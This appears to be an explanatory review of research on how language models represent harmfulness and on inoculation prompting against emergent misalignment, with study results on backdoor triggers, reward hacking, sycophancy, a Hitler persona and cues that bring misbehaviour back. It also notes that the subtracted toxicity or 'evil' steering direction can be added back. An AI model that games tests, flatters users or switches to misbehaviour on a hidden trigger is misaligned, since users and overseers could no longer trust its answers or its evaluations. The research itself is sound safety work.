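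Even a direction that affects behaviour can include many features that have little effect on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for whether a statement was true, in a model instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the model's activations into thousands of simpler features. Of the 100 features that aligned best with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answers were most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of answers, while removing those that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent. They studied truth rather than toxicity, but a toxicity probe could also align with features that have little effect on the model's answers.

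The most relevant evidence on harmful content comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined the internal representations of three ordinary chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the standard formatting that follows it. Harmful requests grouped together at the end of the request, even when the model went on to fulfil them, while at the end of the formatting, requests grouped by whether the model would refuse.

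Zhao and colleagues took a direction for harmfulness from the first place and one for refusal from the second. In one of the models, Llama 2, the two had an overlap of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they designed a test where the directions should have opposite effects. They added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

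This is good evidence that recognising harm and acting on it can depend on different directions, which is one thing researchers mean by decoupling. But these models were trained in the usual way, without masking or harmfulness tags, so finding a similar separation in a tagged or masked model would not prove that the special training had produced it. Wang and colleagues' probe scores for SLUNG have a related limit, because they measure how well a model's activations distinguish toxic comments, not whether the model uses that information to avoid writing them.

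Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to fulfil new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. This measure did not by itself stop the models from complying, but an operator could use it to block requests. As a detector, it often matched or beat Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

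### Steering works in both directions

Steering can increase toxicity as well as reduce it, because an operator can add a direction instead of subtracting it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which proposes a steering method for reducing toxicity, acknowledges that the same features could be used to elicit it. A cleaner direction for toxicity would probably help with both uses.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted an "evil" direction from OLMo-3 7B. They prompted the model to continue text about a character who was either malicious or harmless, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. This gave a working direction after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding directions from early in pretraining to the finished chat model's activations still made it behave more maliciously, so post-training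 had evidently made the behaviour less common without removing the direction behind it.

Li, Chen and colleagues' recipe suits a moderation assistant that a company runs on its own servers. If the weights are public, anyone can leave the steering off. Without it, the model would score 49.5 for toxicity on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 if the developer had never added the 4chan text. A developer could build the subtraction into the released weights, but an attacker who found the subtracted direction could add it back.

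## Does bad behaviour learned under a training prompt stay out of normal use?

Unlike steering, which has to be applied every time the model runs, inoculation prompting is used only during fine-tuning and changes only the prompts in the training data. A developer who needs to train on examples of bad behaviour adds an instruction to those prompts asking for that behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

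Two teams published the idea in October 2025. In most of their experiments, models trained with the instruction misbehaved much less in normal use than models trained on the same examples without it. Later work found that the bad behaviour often returns when a prompt resembles the training prompts, even if that prompt is harmless.

### One training example, with and without the instruction

One experiment by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, comes close to the forum thread. They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 24,000 posts and replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They kept only replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and they wanted the model to pick up the persuasion without the abuse. A made-up example in the same form looks like this:

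| Stage | What the model reads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | A post arguing that cities should ban cars | A training reply that opens with "You are an idiot" and then makes a good case about buses |
| Fine-tuning with inoculation | An instruction to write a mean, disrespectful reply, then the same post | The same training reply |
| Normal use | A new post, without that instruction | The model's own reply, ideally persuasive and civil |

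The developer doesn't have to rewrite the replies or sort them into good and bad. An inoculation prompt, unlike a control token, is written in ordinary language, which a model that follows instructions can already interpret.

As a baseline, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and gave it a safety instruction only during testing. Four of the five inoculation prompts produced lower harassment scores than this baseline on OpenAI's moderation classifier, and strongly worded prompts did better than mild ones. A prompt asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation filter did not work. The successful prompts also made replies slightly more persuasive, but a language model graded persuasiveness and may have scored replies higher just for being polite.

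### Cheating, flattery and misleading clues

Wichers and colleagues also tested reward hacking, which is getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They trained Qwen2 7B entirely on Python programs that gave the right output for the one test shown in the prompt and failed on other inputs. The inoculation prompts were instructions to write that kind of program. With two of the four prompts, the resulting model solved more problems correctly in normal use than Qwen2 had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating programs. Unrelated prompts, such as an instruction not to use a different programming language, worked much worse.

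In another experiment, Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which all the reviews that mentioned ambience, and no others, had high ratings. A model that relies on this pattern does badly on reviews where it is reversed. Describing the pattern in the training prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data.

The results for sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right, are less convincing. Gemma 2B was trained on arithmetic conversations in which the user's answer was always correct and the model praised it. Most prompts stating that the user was right made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later, but replacing "behave" with "respond" in one of them made it much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely gave a genuine correction in a version of this test designed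 to rule out shortcuts, so a model can stop agreeing with wrong answers without learning to correct them.

Inoculation also had side effects. It made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B trained on cheating programs, also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. The Reddit model, by contrast, scored lower for harassment even when told to be mean. Preliminary results in the Reddit and coding experiments suggested that the protection weakens as training continues, perhaps because training gradually changes how the model interprets the instruction.

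### Preventing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported this effect, emergent misalignment, in early 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

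Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in GPT-4.1, in a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned the model on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The unpopular tastes were harmless, but training on them still caused some emergent misalignment. Each fine-tuned model answered eight open-ended questions 100 times, and a judge model counted the misaligned answers.

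Putting a single instruction that describes the assistant as malicious before every training example almost eliminated emergent misalignment in all three cases. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar experiment on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, in which the share of misaligned answers fell from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

However, Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. The instruction referred to malice but not to code, so it prevented the broad change in character but not the narrow habit of writing insecure code. This suited the researchers, who wanted the models to learn the narrow behaviour. A developer who also wants to keep that behaviour out of normal use has to describe it in the training prompt.

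A harmless experiment shows this selectivity more clearly. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt told it to use capitals, the trained model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation. The separation was imperfect, because telling GPT-4.1 to speak Spanish during training also weakened its use of capitals afterwards. This did not happen in the same experiment on a smaller Qwen model.

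Inoculation also worked against a deliberate backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special sequence of characters in the prompt, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Without inoculation, the model gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained the sequence. An inoculation prompt describing an assistant that turns malicious only when an unusual token appears made the trigger much less effective, even though it did not identify the token. Prompts that mentioned malice but no trigger helped much less.

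### Inoculation in commercial training

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended inoculation for production training and stated that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude.

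Anthropic used reinforcement learning, with an inoculation prompt telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen points out an apparent conflict with the experiments he worked on with Wichers and colleagues. General prompts worked well for Anthropic, but Wichers and colleagues needed prompts that described the misbehaviour quite precisely.

The source of the examples may explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates each attempt with the prompt in its context, so the prompt made its misbehaviour likely. In ordinary fine-tuning, the examples usually come from elsewhere, and a vague prompt may do little to make a particular way of cheating more likely.

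### Why would asking for bad behaviour prevent it?

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt leaves the model with less to learn. Suppose the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary post and 0.7 after an instruction to be mean. The loss on that word is 4.6 without the instruction and about 0.4 with it. Training raises the model's score for the word, $z$, in proportion to

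$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = 1 - p,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.3 with it. Without the instruction, training can also reduce the loss by making the model ruder in general, and that change would show up in every later conversation. With the instruction, the model already expects rudeness, so there is less reason for its general character to change. Researchers call this "explaining away" the behaviour.

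Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the effect has a simpler explanation, which they call conditionalization. If every training example begins with the same words, the model may learn to show the trained behaviour only when those words are present. This does not depend on what the words mean, so a fact about a planet could work as well as a request for rudeness. It would also keep good behaviour learned in training out of normal use.

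Tan and colleagues' results favour explaining away. They found that a prompt saying the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while an almost identical placebo with no mention of errors did not. They also taught Qwen2.5 7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob then inoculated it against Spanish about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. The prompt naming Alice had a weaker effect on capitals, and they could not explain why.

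Explaining away also implies that the best prompts will be those that already draw out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found this broadly true, with correlations of 0.57 for reward hacking in Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. But none of their prompts made Qwen2 7B reward hack before training, and some still inoculated it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that standard inoculation prompts often failed to produce the bad behaviour before training, possibly because the original model refused. A prompt could still make the training examples less surprising without changing what the model writes, so a better test would measure the loss on those examples.

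### What happens to the loss

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on answers written in an "evil" persona and had a judge model score the resulting model for evil from 0 to 100. The score was about 92 after ordinary fine-tuning, about 32 when they added a prompt drawn at random from three that asked for evil during training, and close to zero when they used one fixed prompt throughout.

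Before fine-tuning, the model's average loss on the evil answers was 3.703 per token. Prompts asking for evil lowered it to 3.358, equivalent to raising a token's typical probability from about 2.5 to 3.5 percent. Neutral prompts raised the loss slightly, to 3.831. The drop under evil prompts is small, but most of the loss in any text comes from ordinary choices of wording. Grant and colleagues did not separately measure the words that made the answers evil, where the effect should be largest.

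They also tested whether any fixed prompt would work. Models trained with random sentences kept 97 percent of the evil score, and those trained with neutral instructions kept 95 percent. Conditionalization alone can't explain this, because a random sentence marks the training data just as clearly as a request for evil. Prompts asking for sycophancy had intermediate effects that varied widely, with final scores from 12 to 84.

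Inoculation prompts lower the loss by making the training data less surprising, but protection evidently does not always require a lower loss. Grant and colleagues also tried preventative steering, which adds the evil direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. It reduced the evil score about as much as the three prompts did, but at that strength it raised the loss to 3.968.

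A member of Wichers and colleagues' project, commenting under the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, offers another explanation. The prompt may make the model behave worse than its training data, so that training does not strengthen the bad persona. If so, training should push the model's activations away from evil while the prompt is present. Grant and colleagues measured this push on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive means towards evil. It was 0.012 with no protection, 0.002 with the inoculation prompts and −0.021 with preventative steering. The prompts therefore seem to have cancelled most of the push without reversing it. Removing the rest did not change the protection, so inoculation must also work in ways that a single direction does not capture.

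### Good behaviour can get trapped too

Riché and Warncke ran seven experiments, most of which repeat or extend those of the two original teams. In one, they taught a model to answer in French and in a playful tone, using a fixed prompt that asked for playfulness. Without the prompt, the model lost the French as well as the playfulness. Irrelevant prompts sometimes had a similar effect, but in other experiments they had no effect or helped the model carry over what it had learned.

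They then replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that no single wording appeared with every example. This usually restored the wanted behaviour in normal use, but it often brought back much of the unwanted behaviour too. They conclude that conditionalization accounts for some of the benefit that researchers had credited to inoculation, and that the amount varies between experiments. They ran each setting only once and used fairly small models.

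Grant and colleagues' experiments also show signs of conditionalization. When they added capital letters to the evil training answers, the model wrote 99 percent of its text in capitals after ordinary fine-tuning and 55 percent after inoculation with three prompts. A single fixed prompt protected better against evil but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. When they tested the model with a different system prompt (the standing instruction an operator places before a conversation), most of the evil that remained after inoculation disappeared.

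The two processes probably work together. A prompt that describes the behaviour reduces the need for the model to change how it behaves in general, and the prompt's fixed wording gives the model an easy cue to link the behaviour to. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection persists when the inoculation prompt is present, which should not happen if the model has learned the behaviour only as a response to that prompt. But any behaviour the model does link to the prompt could return when the prompt is used again.

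### Clean on the standard questions

Dubiński and colleagues looked for cases where the bad behaviour returns. They call the problem conditional misalignment, in which the model gives acceptable answers to the usual test questions but misaligned ones when the prompt shares some feature with its training data. The misalignment is also broad, so a cue related to programming can bring out extreme opinions or harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code.

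Inoculation is not the only method with this problem. Dubiński and colleagues also tried diluting bad training data with good data, and following bad data with further training on good data. The results below are shares of misaligned answers:

| Model and training data | Standard questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
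| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row is closely related to inoculation, because the user's request gives an innocent reason for the bad code. Betley and colleagues, who introduced this data, found no emergent misalignment and took this as evidence that the model's apparent intentions matter. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result on the standard questions. But when they presented those questions as part of preparing a class, 7.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent of GPT-4o's. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, so the classroom setting alone did not cause the misalignment.

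Dubiński and colleagues next repeated Tan and colleagues' experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under a prompt describing a malicious assistant. Tan and colleagues had already found that a prompt merely describing the model's coding could bring back emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to code or malice, such as requests to be truthful or direct, could do so too. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers up to 31 percent of the time, depending on the prompt.

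### When the inoculation prompt comes back

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When later questions asked for that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time.

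The inoculation prompt described a kind of role play and did not mention Hitler. It succeeded in nine of ten training runs, and in seven of those the model gave Hitler's name in at most 1 percent of answers when it had no system prompt. Inoculation made the persona rarer by default, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100 percent, far above the rate without any inoculation.

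Other cues brought the persona back less reliably. These included different instructions about role play, instructions to do the opposite of the inoculation prompt, and cues that shared only a few words with it. One harmless instruction produced the persona in 90 percent of answers from some models and in none from others, although the models differed only in the randomness of their training. A developer could therefore run the same tests on two seemingly identical models and reach opposite conclusions. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases brought the persona back.

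Claiming to be Hitler is also a narrow measure. On the standard misalignment questions, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6 percent of the time with no system prompt and 13 percent with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11 percent for models without inoculation. By this measure, restoring the prompt cancelled the benefit of inoculation, but left the models only slightly worse than those that were never inoculated.

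### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained a model on text it had not written. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy training. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by asking GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuning it on those answers with the same prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on wrong answers from Qwen3 32B.

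With the training prompt restored, 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on its own text, compared with 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. Similar prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning produced no misalignment in the model trained on its own text. This fits the idea of explaining away, because the prompt was enough to produce the wrong answers even before training. However, training on its own text did not help Qwen3 32B in the same way, so the method is not a dependable fix.

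Reasoning in the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers from Qwen, then tested it with the training prompt restored. When Qwen had answered without reasoning, 18.4 percent of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned. The rate was 3.1 percent when the training text included Qwen's reasoning, which often noted that the user wanted a wrong answer. When Qwen had reasoned but the researchers had removed the reasoning from the training text, the rate was 6.3 percent, so the written reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

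These differences may partly explain why inoculation worked so well at Anthropic, where models trained on their own attempts and reasoned throughout. Reward hacking may also be less closely tied to malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried an off-policy version, in which they rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuned on the result. Misalignment remained after that training, especially in tasks where the model acts on its own over several steps. Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so how much conditional misalignment it leaves is still unknown.

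### Predicting which prompts bring the behaviour back

A developer can't test every prompt, and a prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict its effect. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked at the model's activations instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, including medical, legal and financial, under a prompt describing a malicious assistant. After this training, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training prompt.

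For each new system prompt $t$, Kwon and colleagues recorded the activation $h(q,t)$ just before the model began answering a question $q$. They compared it with $\mu$, the average activation at the same point across the inoculated training examples:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big).$$

Here $Q$ is a set of questions separate from those used to measure misalignment. The cosine measures how close two activations are in direction, so a high $a_t$ means that the prompt puts the model in a state much like its state during training.

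This score ranked prompts by how much misalignment they produced better than a standard measure of similarity in meaning between two texts did:

| Behaviour | Model size | Correlation with activation similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
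| Writing in capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity does especially badly with capitals, probably because an instruction to avoid capitals uses mostly the same words as an instruction to use them. Activation similarity also helps explain why some harmless prompts bring back misalignment, since the model may represent two prompts similarly even when a reader would not consider them alike.

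Kwon and colleagues found a correlation but did not change the activations to see whether the behaviour changed too. They also chose the prompts by hand and tested only one family of models. A developer who has the training data could still use the score to decide which prompts to test first, but it can only rank prompts that somebody has thought of, so it cannot find unexpected ones.

### Lower risk, but harder to measure

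Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation can be worthwhile, provided developers know its limits. It often removes misalignment under ordinary prompts, and they report that it can also make misalignment less common when a cue is present. The persona test is a clear exception. They worry most that a developer will see clean results on standard questions and assume the behaviour has gone.

Testing the moderation assistant with an empty system prompt would be unrealistic, because the operator would certainly give it instructions about rudeness. Those instructions would cover the same subject as an inoculation prompt that asked for mean replies. The persona test suggests that even an instruction never to be rude could occasionally backfire. The danger may be small for ordinary toxicity, since Wichers and colleagues' Reddit model was less abusive even when told to be mean. The operator should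 test the assistant with the exact instructions it will be given in use, with the inoculation prompt, and with the opposite of that prompt.

An operator can block the inoculation prompt, but not every harmless instruction that might also trigger the bad behaviour. Newer versions of the method try to narrow the conditions under which the behaviour appears, but *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) both still report misalignment outside those conditions.

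## Can the boundary around the trained behaviour be made tighter?

Harmless instructions can resemble an inoculation prompt because both use ordinary words. Behaviour tied to a token that appears nowhere else should be much harder to trigger by accident. In September 2026, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Their new token reduced misalignment, but related English words brought much of it back.

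A token with no prior meaning probably can't inoculate a model by itself, because irrelevant prompts had given little protection in Tan and colleagues' experiments. O'Brien and colleagues therefore taught the model what the token meant before training it on any bad examples. (A related method, Token Inoculation, uses a token for hazardous knowledge.) The procedure had five steps:

1. They added a new item, the quarantine token, to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a base model from NVIDIA with 120 billion parameters.
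2. They midtrained the model on 600 million tokens. Half came from synthetic documents about AI systems in a special quarantine mode, and half from text the model had already seen in pretraining, to limit forgetting.
3. They taught it to hold a conversation with 200,000 ordinary examples, none of which mentioned the token.
4. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous financial, medical or extreme-sports advice, under system prompts that used the token to place the model in quarantine mode.
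5. They tested it under a system prompt without the token.

A typical midtraining document contains a conversation and a comment on it. In one document, a user who has been lifting weights reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm. The AI, in quarantine mode, suggests rest, ibuprofen and ice. A researcher then explains in a note that these symptoms could be signs of a cardiac emergency, and that outside quarantine mode the AI would have told the user to seek urgent care.

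A special token has another advantage over a sentence. The developer can ban it from the model's output, as Korbak and colleagues did with their bad token, so that the model can't put itself into quarantine mode.

### What the quarantine token achieved

The main model trained on documents about three kinds of behaviour: risky advice, rogue behaviour such as deception, and helping malicious users. After fine-tuning, it gave risky advice 21 percent of the time without the token. A control model with the same system prompts but none of the documents did so 49 percent of the time. On six broader tests, covering areas such as stated goals and responses to forbidden requests, the main model's average misalignment rate was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for the control.

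Models trained only on documents about rogue behaviour or malicious users also gave less risky advice, so the documents did not have to describe the exact behaviour in the fine-tuning data. This matters because a developer may not know in advance what kind of bad behaviour that data contains.

But some of the protection did not depend on descriptions of harm. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote documents in which quarantine mode made an AI steer every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or did not change its behaviour. These harmless documents reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by about 13, while documents about unsafe behaviour reduced them by about 32 and 20 points respectively. So roughly two thirds of the reduction in broader misalignment might have come from merely having a special mode, perhaps because the model learned to behave differently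 whenever the prompt named that mode.

Harmless habits learned with the token did carry over to answers without it. In four further versions of the risky advice, the answers were written in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or a poetic style. Models trained on these still used the style when the token was absent, but gave bad advice less often. German and Shakespearean English carried over about as well as they did with a plain inoculation prompt, while capital letters and the poetic style carried over less well. The model probably knew all four styles from pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could learn a new skill in quarantine mode and use it elsewhere.

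Plain inoculation prompting also protected better overall. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model using 64 paraphrases of an instruction to give dangerous advice, with no special midtraining. This copy gave less risky advice than any of the quarantine models and did about as well on the broader tests. A developer who can write such an instruction has little reason to generate 300 million tokens of midtraining documents.

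Only the reinforcement learning result favoured the token. A judge model rewarded Nemotron for giving dangerous advice, and without protection Nemotron became misaligned almost all the time. Midtraining on documents about the three kinds of unsafe behaviour kept misalignment close to zero in every run when the token was absent. With plain inoculation, the bad behaviour spread to ordinary use in at least one run. Documents about baking and the bridge gave no reliable protection, so the content of the documents evidently mattered more than it had in fine-tuning.

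The advantage disappeared when the task was more complicated. In a second set of runs, the model also earned rewards for obeying formatting rules, such as ending every sentence with the word "conference". Under both methods, it learned to follow such rules in ordinary use, but plain inoculation gave better protection. Adding formatting rules to the test questions also made the quarantine models noticeably more misaligned, while the inoculated models barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the rules had become a second cue for bad behaviour. An inoculation prompt already tells the model to behave badly, so the model has less reason to associate that behaviour with the formatting rules.

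### Bigger models, more documents and negation neglect

The method worked consistently only with the 120-billion-parameter model. It was unreliable with a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and with a 550-billion-parameter one it reduced broader misalignment but not risky advice. With the 550-billion-parameter model, harmless documents also worked about as well as those about unsafe behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the settings for the 120-billion-parameter model, so different settings might help at other sizes, but a developer would have to search for them each time.

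More midtraining didn't reliably help either. The researchers trained nine copies of the 120-billion-parameter model on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of quarantine documents. The smallest amount had little effect. The rates were lowest at 300 million tokens, with 26 percent for risky advice and 19 percent for broader misalignment. At 1.8 billion, they had risen to 38 and 26 percent. Some of this variation may be chance, since the main model, trained on a different sample of 300 million tokens, gave risky advice 21 percent of the time. But the 12-point rise in risky advice is probably too large to be chance alone.

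A possible cause is negation neglect, which Mayne and colleagues describe in a 2026 paper: models trained on documents have trouble learning that something is false or holds only under certain conditions. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Mayne and colleagues found the same difficulty with safety-relevant behaviour. Every quarantine document pairs an example of an AI behaving badly with a statement that it does so only in quarantine mode. If the model learns the behaviour more readily than the restriction, training on more of these documents could strengthen the bad behaviour outside quarantine mode.

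This is plausible because, under the ordinary training loss, the model practises giving bad medical advice when it learns to predict that advice in the document about jaw pain. Predicting the researcher's note only gives it practice in writing notes about safe behaviour, which it then has to connect to its own conduct.

However, negation neglect alone had not made the main model misbehave. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave no such advice in the test, and its rate of misbehaviour on the broader tests was 2 percent. If the documents caused harm, they did so by changing what the model learned from the later fine-tuning examples. O'Brien and colleagues offer negation neglect as a possible explanation and leave testing it to future work.

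### The word "quarantine" is enough

A new token should at least have kept ordinary prompts from bringing back the bad behaviour. To check, O'Brien and colleagues tested the main model with three system prompts that described it as an AI assistant in some mode, using ordinary English words and never the token:

| Model and system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine model, no mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
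| Quarantine model, "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Quarantine model, "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine model, "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |
| Control model, no mode mentioned | 49% | 41% |

The word "quarantine" removed all the protection against risky advice and most of the protection against broader misalignment. None of these prompts had any such effect before the model was exposed to the risky advice, so the words themselves do not explain the result.

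The token was new, but the documents that gave it meaning described it in ordinary English, in terms of controlled environments, special modes and research. The model probably came to represent it much as it represents "sandbox" or "simulation". A token must have a meaning to inoculate, and other words can come close to any meaning it has. The three test prompts were also worded like the training prompts, which may explain some of the leakage.

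The models trained with reinforcement learning had a similar weakness. Replacing the token with an English synonym, or telling the model that it was not in quarantine mode, often brought out bad behaviour, although the effect varied widely between runs. Some of these models used the word "quarantine" to describe their own state.

### Teaching good behaviour under ordinary prompts

Changing the marker did not close the gap, so other researchers changed what the model learns when the marker is absent. Standard inoculation prompting gives the model no examples of how to behave under other prompts.

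The forum post *Selective inoculation* describes a small test of a partial remedy, which is to apply the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the bad trait. When the wanted habit was writing in capital letters, this preserved some of the habit while still limiting the bad trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues developed the approach much further in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, which introduces stratified inoculation prompting.

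Their method assumes that a developer can find a few clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In the main experiments these made up 5 percent of the data, or about 250 examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training run, and gave the remaining, mixed examples the usual inoculation prompt. The clean examples appeared under four kinds of prompt:

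- neutral ones, such as a request to be helpful;
- irrelevant statements, such as one about how long honey keeps;
- requests for the opposite behaviour, such as careful financial advice;
- explicit orders not to follow the inoculation prompt.

A developer using the Reddit replies from Change My View would look for the few that were both persuasive and civil. The developer would then train the model on those replies under many instructions, including instructions never to be rude. This addresses the danger that an operator's rule against rudeness will trigger what the model learned from rude replies.

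Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the method in six experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured leakage under six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the bad behaviour, using wording that had not appeared in training. The scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

| Unwanted behaviour | Plain inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Training only on clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
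| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Writing in capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The last column describes models trained on clean versions of every example, which a developer would not normally have. Stratified inoculation came close to these models in several cases but did much worse on financial advice. Some of the remaining score is not leakage, because the model scored 27.8 for sycophancy under a standard prompt before fine-tuning.

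The rate of emergent misalignment on general questions under a standard prompt also fell, from 28.5 to 12.6 percent for models trained on financial advice, from 11.0 to 2.1 percent for those trained on extreme-sports advice, and from 29.3 to 10.6 percent for those trained on medical advice.

Part of the improvement came from repeating the clean examples. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on them, leakage still fell, but by less, so showing good behaviour under varied prompts also helped. The most persistent leaks in the three bad-advice experiments came from prompts with the same sentence structure as the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice."

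The method depends heavily on the quality of the clean examples. Average leakage rose from 22.4 with no labelling errors to 29.7 when 5 percent of the supposedly clean examples contained the bad behaviour, and to 43.8 when 25 percent did. The opposite mistake, putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt, did almost no harm even when half of the examples there were clean. A developer should therefore label an example clean only when it very likely is. For the moderation assistant, the more damaging error would be a veiled insult that a toxicity classifier misses. Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced their errors at random, whereas a classifier would probably miss the same kinds of insult repeatedly.

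A developer with 250 clean examples could also discard everything else and train on those alone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this, repeating the examples about 20 times to match the length of the other runs. This produced less leakage than stratified inoculation, 4.6 compared with 11.5 on a scale where the original model scores 0 and a model trained on uninoculated bad examples scores 100. But the model learned the wanted behaviour less well, reaching 91 percent of the level achieved with a full set of clean examples, compared with 97 percent for stratified inoculation. In the financial experiment, the repeated training also damaged the model so badly that 287 of its 600 answers were unusable.

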